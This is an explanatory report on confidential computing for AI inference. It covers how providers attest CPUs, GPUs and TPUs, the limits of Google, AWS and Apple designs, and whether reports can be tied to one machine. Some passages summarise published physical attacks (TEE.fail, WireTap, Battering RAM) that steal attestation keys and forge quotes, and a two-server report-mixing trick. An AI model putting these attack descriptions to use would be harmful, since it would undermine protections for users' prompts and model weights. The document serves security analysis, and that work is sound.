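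Instead, 42 of the 51 research designs in the survey use a CPU's TEE in some way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this bridging when the accelerator has no TEE of its own or doesn't use it, and they describe two ways to do it.

In one design, either CPU hardware or the hypervisor allows only the TEE to access the accelerator. For example, the system might reserve certain CPU cores for the TEE and let only those cores run code that uses the accelerator. It might also set aside accelerator memory that the CPU side can write to but not read, so prompts can be sent in but not copied back out. A matching area in the TEE receives the answers.

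In the other, the entire virtual machine is the TEE, and the accelerator belongs to it. This needs no special handling, but the operating system and all its services are inside the protected boundary, and a flaw in any of them could expose the data.

Suppose a company serves a model from a confidential VM, using an accelerator that cannot attest. The customer checks the CPU's report and finds the approved kernel, driver and inference server. The prompt then goes from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted, so someone with a probe on the connection could read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn of side channels. They add that the accelerator still needs memory encryption, internal isolation and a way to turn off debugging, which a chip without a TEE is likely to lack.

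The measured driver might reject an unknown device, but it cannot verify what a device reports about itself without a signature from the chip. Genuine hardware can also be compromised. Wang and colleagues cite an attack in which malicious firmware for a small controller inside the accelerator steals or alters the protected data. The attack targets designs that leave the accelerator's driver unprotected.

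A separate security chip on the connection to the accelerator can encrypt the traffic and attest the accelerator using its own root of trust, so the accelerator needs no new circuits. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker, and data is still unencrypted between the chip and the accelerator. AMD's approach for Instinct GPUs instead uses the TDISP standard to encrypt the link up to the GPU.

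### Google's hardened TPU platform

Google has published the most detailed account of a substitute for chip attestation. Its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models for phone features that need more computing power than the phone has. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with privacy and security comparable to a typical TEE. Nobody can open a shell on these machines, and attestation covers the software from the first replaceable code up to the operating system. The root of trust is Titan, Google's security chip.

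The phone doesn't receive a report from the TPU. It relies on a chain of checks inside Google, as Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain:

1. The phone's software contains a public key for the service. Google's key service, Keystore, holds the private half.
2. The server that receives requests runs in a confidential VM. It sends its attestation report to Borg Prime, which manages all the work on Google's network.
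3. Borg Prime checks the report and issues a token that is valid for a limited time.
4. Keystore decrypts the phone's messages for the server only if the server has this token.
5. The server passes the request to other machines, and finally to the TPU platform. These machines identify themselves to one another with tokens from Borg Prime too.

If Borg Prime issued a token to a modified server, the phone would notice nothing.

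Anderson and colleagues work for the security company NCC Group, which reviewed the system for Google between April and September 2025. The review took 100 person-days:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system, including the TPU platform | 21 |
| Attestation and encryption between the phone, the front-end server and internal servers | 20 |
| Front-end server code, the relay that hides users' network addresses, the transparency log and the rules on outgoing traffic | 44 |
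| Writing the public summary | 15 |

The TPU platform therefore got only a share of the first 21 days, and the detailed phase didn't examine its hardware or firmware. The review also excluded the AMD-based platform for the confidential VMs, the phone apps, and the implementation of the protocol that encrypts traffic between internal servers. Those exclusions are reasonable for a review of this length, but they cover much of what a customer would want checked.

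The reviewers reported 11 findings and rated none of them above medium risk. Two of the three medium-risk findings could let an attacker overload a server. The third could sometimes let an attacker link a request to a user by its timing, although the number of people using the service makes this hard.

Some of the checks were light. The reviewers looked at lists of more than 370 services that the system may contact, but had little background on what each one does. These lists don't stop a malicious program, which can ignore them. The reviewers also didn't have the access to test for themselves that a crash doesn't save users' data to disk, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs.

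Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a malicious employee, but not if Google as a whole decides to expose their data. They consider this limit unavoidable because Google designs the hardware that processes the data. Computing on encrypted data would remove the need for trust, but it is still many orders of magnitude too slow for AI models.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Google publishes hashes of the programs in a public ledger, but at the time of NCC Group's review, an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to trace a running program back to its source. NCC Group also couldn't tell whether the ledger covered every configuration file that affects security. In November 2025, Google still listed outside inspection of the attestation evidence as planned for future releases.

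elsiejang1 reports in a footnote that, a month before Google published its description, a Google representative at a Confidential Computing Consortium workshop confirmed that TPUs did not yet support accelerator-level confidential computing. The representative thought more customer demand might put it on the roadmap. This is compatible with Google's description, because Google can lock down the servers in its own service and check them with Titan even if the TPU has no TEE that a cloud customer can attest. But "comparable to a typical TEE" is Google's own judgement of its platform, and customers have no report from the chip to check it against.

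Infobae's *Google presenta las nuevas TPU 8tx y 8i Max* (2026) reports that Google has since announced the TPU 8tx, meant for governments and regulated companies. Google promises that data and weights stay protected and isolated during processing, with almost no loss of performance according to Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

The TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, Google's training chip. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* lists an AMD EPYC host processor in place of Google's Arm-based Axion. AMD's server processors support confidential VMs, so part of the protection probably comes from the host. Either the TPU 8t already contained the necessary security circuits, or Google has connected the TPU to AMD's TEE. Google doesn't state which on its product page, so a customer can't tell from it whether to expect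 a report signed by the TPU.

### AWS's signature on the whole instance

AWS attests the software of an instance (a rented virtual machine) through NitroTPM, a virtual TPM whose evidence AWS signs. A model's owner can use this evidence for attested key release. On an instance with Trainium chips, the evidence could cover the driver and the inference server, but it contains no signature from the chips themselves.

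AWS backs this with restrictions on its own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath AWS's virtual machines, is designed to give operators no access to customers' data. AWS includes this guarantee in its service terms, and a third party has reviewed the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that outsiders generally struggle to verify such controls themselves.

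elsiejang1 notes that customers who rent NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing support from AWS can combine Nitro's isolation with the GPU's own protection. A company that serves one model on both Trainium and NVIDIA chips may therefore have two quite different kinds of evidence for the same weights, and a thief would target the less secure machine.

### Apple's servers in two kinds of data centre

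Apple's original Private Cloud Compute servers use Apple's own chips, which combine the CPU and GPU. There is no separate accelerator, and the attestation describes the whole server. There is also no independent party, because Apple designs the chip, writes the operating system and runs the data centre. To compensate, Apple publishes its software for inspection.

The system's newer servers on Google Cloud combine Google's Titan chip with the Intel and NVIDIA hardware, and NVIDIA confirms that the GPUs are Blackwell models running in confidential-computing mode. Apple still runs its own servers alongside them, according to InfoQ (2026). When Apple announced the expansion in June 2026, it expected to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

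On Google's machines, Apple uses other safeguards in addition to confidential computing. It treats the host's operating system and firmware as components it has to trust, and holds them to the same rules on publication and administrator access as the software inside the confidential VM. An append-only ledger lists every Google machine in the system.

For any component that could leak users' data, Apple also requires software attestation backed by at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who extracted one vendor's key, or persuaded that vendor to cooperate, could forge only that vendor's part of the evidence. No other service described so far makes this a general rule. The rule requires a machine with chips from several companies, so Apple's own servers can't easily meet it.

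### Timing a program on the GPU

A customer can also look for evidence in how fast a GPU works. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, used this idea to check a program on an NVIDIA A100, which can't attest. A verifier runs on the same machine in an Intel SGX enclave:

1. The verifier loads a special program onto the GPU and sends it an unpredictable challenge.
2. The program computes a checksum of its own code. The challenge determines the order in which it reads the code, and the work occupies the whole GPU.
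3. The verifier computes the same checksum and compares the results. It also measures how long the GPU took.
4. If the checksum is right and came back in time, the two agree on a key. The GPU program then accepts only commands that carry proof of this key.

An attacker who changes the program has to hide the change, which takes extra instructions and therefore extra time. Over 100 runs, the unmodified program averaged 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The alarm threshold was 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds. With one extra instruction in the loop, the shortest time was 0.4966 seconds, just above the threshold.

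The one-instruction test left out an important defence, self-modifying code. Without it, an attacker could keep a clean copy of the program in memory, compute the checksum over that copy, and run an altered version. SAGE can prevent this by rewriting some of its own instructions as it runs, so that the code it checks is also the code it executes. With self-modifying code, the program reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, which leaves spare capacity where an attacker might hide extra work. Another version got back to full speed, but the verifier then needed about 8 minutes on an AMD processor, or 39 on an Intel one, to compute the expected checksum.

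The random reading order can also leave some memory locations unread. The researchers calculate a probability of 0.0085 that the program never reads a particular location, and call this negligible. Nearly 1% seems too high to call negligible, though repeating the test with new challenges would reduce the probability.

Once SAGE has set up the key, it adds less than 5% to the running time of GPU programs that take longer than about 14 milliseconds, not counting encryption.

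SAGE's assumptions make it unsuitable for a customer who distrusts the provider. It treats the GPU's hardware and firmware as trustworthy, and the verifier must know exactly which GPU is installed and how fast it runs. A provider could secretly install a faster GPU and use the time it saves to run altered code. Ivanov and colleagues intended SAGE for an owner, or a customer of a trusted cloud provider, who is worried about a remote attacker. It was a reasonable stopgap for the A100, but it can't replace the H100's attestation.

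### Fingerprints of a rented GPU

Alpay and Alpay instead use timing to try to tell a customer who rents a GPU whether it is the same device as yesterday, whether it is the advertised model, and roughly where it is. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to read different regions of memory. The chip's physical layout affects these times. A "topology certificate" summarizes the times and includes hashes of the program, its settings and the underlying data, so someone without a GPU can check the certificate later.

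The paper reports tests on five rented GPUs. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, a processing unit's timing typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, so the fingerprint is very stable. The timing pattern alone was also enough to assign every processing unit to the right device. But that test compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, different products that a customer can already tell apart by counting their processing units. It doesn't show that the method could distinguish two RTX 5090s, and the paper leaves that to earlier research.

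The evidence about a GPU's type is better:

| GPU | Pattern in the timings | Extra time to reach the far half |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | One uniform memory system | None |
| H200 | Two groups of 66 processing units | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Two groups of 74 processing units | 30 cycles |

A provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have trouble reproducing the B200's pattern. The paper doesn't test whether the method can distinguish closely related GPUs such as the H100 and H200.

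For location, the method measures how long a message takes to travel from computers at known places to the server and back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which limits the distance:

greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × ⅔ × speed of light

The round trip between the B200 and the nearest measuring computer took 0.79 milliseconds, so the server could be at most 79 km from that computer. Combining 168 measurements placed the B200 within 44 km of its advertised site and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. An earlier test on another server used only 30 computers, and the tightest limit any of them gave was 3,168 km. That test wrongly accepted Reykjavik as the location of a server in Sofia. A dishonest provider can delay its replies to make the server seem farther away, but can't make them arrive before a signal could cover the distance.

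The hardware doesn't sign the timings, so the verifier can confirm that the summary matches its hashes, but not that the numbers came from a real measurement. The certificate's formula also contains no nonce, so a provider that once recorded a genuine fingerprint might be able to submit it again. The method is more convincing when customers run the program themselves, as long as the host doesn't tamper with the program.

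People who use a model through an API can't run programs on its GPU, so they would need the provider's cooperation. The certificate also can't show which firmware or model is running, and it doesn't keep prompts secret. Alpay and Alpay agree that attestation by the chip is stronger where a customer can get it. NVIDIA supports confidential computing on the B200, but they say that GPU has no route to it, probably because of a limitation in the rented service.

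### A provider's signature against a chip's

There is a good case for having the provider sign evidence about its whole platform. This evidence can cover the host's firmware and the driver, which NVIDIA's GPU report omits, and the approach works with accelerators that have no root of trust. The provider can also divide the power to approve software among several departments. Google's design prevents a single rogue administrator from getting at the data, and a rogue administrator is a more common danger than a company-wide conspiracy.

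A signature from the chip is useful because the machine's operator doesn't hold the signing key. A small cloud company that rents out an H100, for example, can't forge the chip's attestation report. When the provider signs the evidence instead, it is vouching for itself. Having an outside company check the evidence solves only part of this problem. InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert now does this for Google Cloud's confidential machines, which guards against Google misreporting the result of a check. But DigiCert would still depend on whoever signed the original evidence.

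This advantage shrinks when the provider also makes the chip. If a future TPU signed its own reports, Google would still have manufactured the TPU, certified its key and published the reference values. The signature would be harder for an employee to forge, and outsiders could finally check it, but it wouldn't protect anyone from Google itself. Someone worried about the company would do better with an accelerator from one company in a data centre run by another. For someone worried about a dishonest employee, a provider's signature can be enough if independent auditors have examined the accelerator as closely as the software around it. NCC Group's review of the TPU platform didn't examine the accelerator that closely.

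## Can the reports be tied to one machine, and can they be forged?

Currently, only software inside the confidential VM connects a CPU's report to a GPU's report, so the connection is only as reliable as the CPU's evidence about that software. In 2025, researchers with physical access to a fully updated Intel server and less than $1,000 of equipment forged such evidence by extracting a key from the server and using it to sign false reports. Proof of a machine's location helps only customers who trust the company that runs the data centre.

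### Two genuine reports from two machines

Suppose a dishonest operator has two servers. The first runs a confidential VM but has an ordinary GPU whose memory the operator can read. The second has an H100 in confidential-computing mode. The operator shows customers a CPU report from the first server and a GPU report from the second. Both signatures lead back to the manufacturers' root certificates, but the prompts go to the ordinary GPU.

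Neither the CPU's report nor the GPU's includes an identifier for the other chip. Intel (2026) publishes a sample of the combined token that its attestation service issues. The token has identifiers for the processor's platform and for each GPU, but no field shows that they are in the same server. Intel's client collects the two sets of evidence separately, and the documentation allows for a GPU server that is "local or remote".

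Putting the CPU and GPU results in one token is convenient, but it doesn't prove that the chips are in the same machine. A customer who checks only the overall GPU result can also miss a problem with the CPU. In Intel's sample, the overall GPU result is "true", while the CPU part has the status "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories.

If both reports contain the customer's nonce, both chips signed after the customer sent it. This doesn't prove that the chips are in the same machine, because the operator could have passed the nonce to two servers.

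### How the driver connects the CPU to the GPU

The connection comes from the encrypted session between the confidential VM and the GPU. In a complete deployment, it works like this:

1. The CPU's evidence covers the VM's kernel, the NVIDIA driver and the program that checks the GPU.
2. While the GPU starts, the driver opens a session with it using SPDM, the standard that network cards also use for attestation. The two agree there on the keys for all their later traffic.
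3. The checking program sends the GPU a nonce and checks its signed report.
4. The VM puts a hash of the GPU's report in the guest-supplied field of its own report, as Omega does, so that the CPU's signature covers both.
5. The customer checks the CPU report and concludes that the approved driver will send the prompt only to the GPU that passed.

The VM's software must check that the GPU that signed the report is the same one it has a session with. A remote customer can't observe this directly. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running containers on confidential VMs, therefore calls the CPU the trust anchor for attestation. Intel likewise warns that checking a GPU alone isn't a complete solution.

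Gu and colleagues recorded what the driver does and found that it agrees on session keys with the GPU while the GPU is starting, before anyone checks the attestation report. On their account, an encrypted session with a GPU is no evidence that anyone attested it. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, but Gu and colleagues' account is more convincing because it rests on observation.

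### If the VM is dishonest

Gu and colleagues point out that a compromised VM undermines the GPU's protection too, because the VM holds all the sensitive data before the GPU gets it and has full power to configure the GPU. A modified driver could send prompts to an ordinary GPU while presenting the report of a protected one. What the two reports prove together therefore depends on the CPU's side:

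| State of the CPU's evidence | What the two reports establish together |
|---|---|
| It covers only the processor and virtual firmware | A genuine confidential VM and a genuine GPU exist somewhere |
| It also covers the kernel, the driver and the checking program | The VM started with software that sends data only to a GPU it has checked |
| It covers all of this, but someone has since broken into the VM | The connection was sound at the start and may not be now |
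| Someone signed it with a stolen key | A genuine GPU exists somewhere |

The host can sometimes corrupt a VM without changing its launch measurement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes one such attack, called BadAML. The host gives every VM tables that describe its virtual hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs with access to the VM's private memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD SEV-SNP machine.

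Intel's virtual firmware can record the tables in the first runtime register, so a verifier may be able to detect a malicious table. But the verifier needs reference values, and according to the post, Google Cloud publishes no signed values for these tables. A customer who ignores that register might accept a VM that the host controls.

### Device assignment with TDISP

TDISP, the standard that would let a GPU access a confidential VM's private memory directly, would also make the connection between the chips more secure. A CPU normally blocks all devices from that memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains how AMD's version makes an exception:

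1. The GPU proves its identity to the VM using SPDM, and hardware encrypts the PCIe link.
2. The VM verifies the GPU's identity and firmware.
3. If the VM accepts the GPU, it becomes part of the VM's trusted environment.
4. The part of the CPU that controls device access then lets this GPU, and no other device, read and write the VM's private memory.

On Intel machines, the TDX module manages this access. In both designs the CPU enforces the VM's decision, and NVIDIA's driver no longer has to encrypt each transfer itself. A host's attempt to swap the GPU afterwards would fail because the replacement wouldn't have the keys for the link.

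TDISP wouldn't remove the need to trust the VM, since the VM decides which GPU to accept. AMD's attestation report shows whether TDISP is present, but *AMD SEV-SNP* doesn't mention a field for the accepted GPU's identity, so a remote customer would probably still learn it from the VM's software. A forged CPU report could also falsely show that TDISP was on.

Deployment has been slow, and support in Linux is arriving in stages. AMD's developer Alexey Kardashevskiy lists four phases for Linux in the introduction to a set of patches, *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026):

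| Phase | What Linux gains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Encryption of the PCIe link, on the host only |
| 2 | The steps by which a VM locks and accepts a device |
| 3 | Protected access between the device and the VM's private memory |
| 4 | Device attestation, with certificates and measurements |

The February 2026 patches were for phase 2. In March, Intel's developers proposed code for link encryption alone, which Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, describes as a prerequisite for the rest. They hoped to get it into Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". By April, Kardashevskiy had direct access to private memory working in a development version "with some little hacks".

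Since NVIDIA's driver has also continued to use staging buffers, a customer should assume that the driver in the VM makes the connection unless the provider can show otherwise.

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to an Intel server can forge the CPU's evidence, which breaks everything built on that evidence. Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed the attack in October 2025 and summarized it in an IEEE poster in 2026.

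A server's memory modules are separate from the CPU, so encrypted data travels between them over connections that someone in the room can reach. The researchers built a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records this traffic. The second-hand parts cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment.

The attack works because current server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address gives the same encrypted value each time, so an observer can infer secrets from repeated values.

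On Intel machines, the researchers obtained the provisioning certification key. Intel certifies this key for each processor, and the key certifies the one that signs quotes. They took it from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's service gives. With this key, they could sign a quote with any contents on any computer, and the quote would pass verification.

The researchers then tested two applications that use dstack, Phala's system for confidential VMs. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation with a GPU report from a different computer while running with no protection. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that attackers could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections".

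The GPU report was genuine, so the researchers didn't have to break NVIDIA's signature. But the report described a GPU that wasn't doing the work. The forged CPU report claimed that the machine was running software that should have detected this, but it wasn't. Signatures from two manufacturers don't help much if each covers a different chip. Apple's rule for its servers at Google is stronger because it requires two independent vendors to back the evidence about the same software.

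A forged quote undermines all four claims about a model server. The forger can fill in the launch measurement of approved software, a runtime register with the right model digest, a debug flag set to off, and a public key whose matching private key is on an ordinary computer. A customer would encrypt the prompt to that key and see no error.

The results for AMD are less severe, but still serious. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM on a recent AMD processor, even though AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor was available. They don't claim to have forged an AMD attestation report. AMD's reports come from a separate security processor, whereas Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where the device can observe them. But an attacker who can take keys from a VM might also take the private key that decrypts customers'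 prompts, and could then read the prompts even though the AMD report was genuine.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on older DDR4 memory came shortly before TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5.

| Attack | Memory | Method in general terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | A signing key, and forged SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory | Secrets from protected memory |
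| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Forged SGX and TDX quotes; keys from an AMD confidential VM |

Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 as the processors affected by the newest attack. According to the Ritual engineer's post, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, so hourly checks by a guard would do little to stop either attack.

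Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how the processor encrypts memory. Its older SGX for personal computers resisted attacks better because the encryption varied with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up this variation to protect up to 1 TB on servers. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to expect a robust hardware fix in 2026.

### The manufacturers' replies

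Intel replied that the research didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

This is a reasonable answer for a machine in a large cloud provider's data centre. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to get the equipment past all of this, install it in a working server and leave unnoticed. A large provider would also lose a lot of business if customers found out it had attacked them.

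The answer is much weaker when the customer suspects the operator:

| Who runs the building | Whom the customer suspects | Do the building's guards help? |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud provider | The AI company that rents the server | Yes, if the customer can confirm that the server is there |
| A large cloud provider | One of its employees | Usually, though some employees have access to the servers |
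| The AI company itself | The AI company | No |
| A small hosting company or an individual | That host | No |

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Targon, a marketplace where outsiders offer their own servers with GPUs. Targon sends each server an encrypted VM image, and a key service releases the disk key after the VM passes Intel's attestation. Each server's owner has unlimited physical access to it. If the key service relied only on the quote (the signed attestation report), an owner with a stolen Intel key could presumably forge a quote and receive the disk key.

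Protection against remote attackers and other tenants is still useful, even if the manufacturer's guarantee excludes physical attacks. But such a guarantee doesn't support the claim, made by many AI services that advertise confidential computing, that users don't need to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues make the same criticism of blockchain projects that let anyone join with a valid report. According to the Ritual engineer, every blockchain project that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

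### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether the processor is in a guarded data centre or somebody's garage. *Mind the Gap*, a short 2026 paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, uses the name "Proof of Cloud" for cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a known data-centre operator, and compares two ways of producing it.

One way to tie a report to a known machine is to check it against a signed list of CPUs. Each processor has an identifier that appears in its evidence or in the manufacturer's certificate. Under Intel's scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner of a data centre signs the identifiers of its machines, and a verifier checks that the identifier in a quote is on the list. Sakurai reports that Intel now ships the scheme as part of its attestation software. Intel's sample token includes a platform identifier, so the comparison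 itself is simple.

Sakurai's own system, TEE Anchor, extends the idea to AMD and Arm processors and lets any organization sign such a list. In the prototype, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. AMD's VLEK, a signing key that ties a report to a cloud provider, is a narrower equivalent, but AMD appears to offer it only to cloud providers.

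A list also protects against forged quotes. Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the processor it came from, so a quote signed with that key carries the identifier of the attacker's machine, which isn't on the list. If the CPU is on the list and its measured software is sound, a verifier can then trust the driver's check of the GPU.

Sakurai adds that lists could help against diversion attacks. If two machines run identical approved software, someone on the network may be able to redirect a customer's connection from one to the other without the customer noticing. A list rules out a second machine that an attacker can physically reach, though it doesn't prevent the switch itself.

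The other approach is Data Center Execution Assurance, which Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, built on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud. It uses a TPM, the security chip that records how a machine starts, or a cloud provider's virtual version of one:

1. The CPU and the virtual TPM each record how the VM starts.
2. The verifier requests a signed record from both, with a nonce.
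3. A certificate from the cloud provider shows that the TPM belongs to its data centre.
4. The verifier checks that the two records agree.

The design has a stronger form for customers who rent a whole physical server, where the hypervisor's operator may be dishonest. A physical TPM records the host's software, and the virtual TPM can use its signing key only if that software is unchanged. The VM then includes a hash of this key in its CPU report. This is meant to stop a "mix-and-match" attack, in which the operator runs the VM on their own machine and forwards the TPM requests to a cloud machine with unmodified software.

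Rezabek and colleagues prove that the design resists such attacks, but the proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature. TEE.fail breaks that assumption for Intel. Someone who can forge a CPU report could copy in the values from a genuine TPM record, and the comparison would succeed. Combining the TPM check with a list of known CPUs would therefore be safer. The TPM check is still useful because Intel's ownership endorsements contain no evidence about the hypervisor, which can spy on a VM without any physical attack.

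A third option is a register run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organizations. Members verify where machines are, for example by visiting them, and a majority must approve each entry.

| Method | Who vouches for the location | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP only |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only; nothing about the hypervisor |
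| TEE Anchor | Any organization the verifier trusts | Only a prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The provider, through its TPMs | Needs runtime registers, which SEV-SNP lacks; a TPM signature takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent members | Each machine needs costly verification |

These records can all become outdated. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove a listed machine from the building, and the machine would still pass until the endorsement expired or someone updated the list.

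They also can't help a customer who suspects the party that signs the list. If an AI company runs its own data centre and signs its own list of CPUs, the list proves that the machines are in a place where the company has physical access to them. This customer needs an outside party to control access to the servers or inspect them regularly, and neither Intel's nor AMD's attestation provides that.

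### Revocation after a theft

A manufacturer that learns of a stolen key can revoke the key's certificate. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's certificates expire on 31 December 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to invalidate them. The certificates for NVIDIA's reference values expire in 2027.

Revocation can't happen until someone discovers the theft. A forged report looks like any other, and an operator who attacks their own server has no reason to tell Intel. Even after learning of the theft, the manufacturer may take time to act. Sakurai therefore lets the organization that signed the list of CPUs remove a machine itself. As another safeguard, a factory reset in Intel's scheme gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless.

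A firmware update can fix a software flaw, and a verifier can then require the new version. This doesn't work for TEE.fail, which stole the key from a fully updated machine. An attacker could repeat the theft after the next update because the memory encryption would be the same.

Checking revocation online also makes attestation depend on another service. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error and issues no combined token. This is safer because accepting a GPU without the check would let an attacker use a revoked key by blocking the connection. But a provider whose servers must pass attestation before they receive a decryption key might not be able to start new ones during an outage. Intel offers a local program for checking the GPU, though it still gets revocation data and reference values from NVIDIA.

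### Trust in the manufacturer's keys

Revocation doesn't protect anyone from the manufacturer. Sakurai says the manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret it comes from. The Ritual engineer suggests that a government could secretly order Intel or AMD to hand over keys for particular processors, and order the cloud provider to supply the encrypted data. The engineer calls this speculative, and the main example given, the US national security letter, is a demand for records, not an order to help forge attestation reports.

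A manufacturer could produce false evidence even if it hadn't kept any chip's key. Whoever controls its root key could create a new key pair, certify it as belonging to a genuine processor, and use it to sign any report. A list of known CPUs would make this harder, because the false certificate would need an identifier from the list. But the list wouldn't stop the manufacturer, which knows or can look up the identifiers of real machines.

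### Elliptic-curve signatures

Someone who broke the signature method itself could forge reports without touching a server. The keys that Chuang and colleagues extracted on Intel and AMD machines made elliptic-curve signatures, a common type whose keys are related like this:

public key = d × G

G is a fixed, publicly known point on a curve, and d is the private key. Multiplying G by d means adding d copies of G together by the curve's rules, which a computer can do quickly even when d is enormous. If the curve is well chosen, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer work out d from the public key in a reasonable time, though a sufficiently large quantum computer could.

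TEE.fail steals the private key d by observing a computer while it uses the key, not by solving this mathematical problem. Each theft therefore affects one processor, and revoking that processor's certificate limits the damage. A mathematical break would affect every chip that uses the method, so revoking individual certificates would be useless.

The US has published newer signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, but moving attestation to them could take years. NVIDIA burns each GPU's identity key into the chip, and the first code that uses the key is in read-only memory. Existing chips may therefore be unable to switch completely to the new signatures, even if the manufacturer updates the rest of their firmware.
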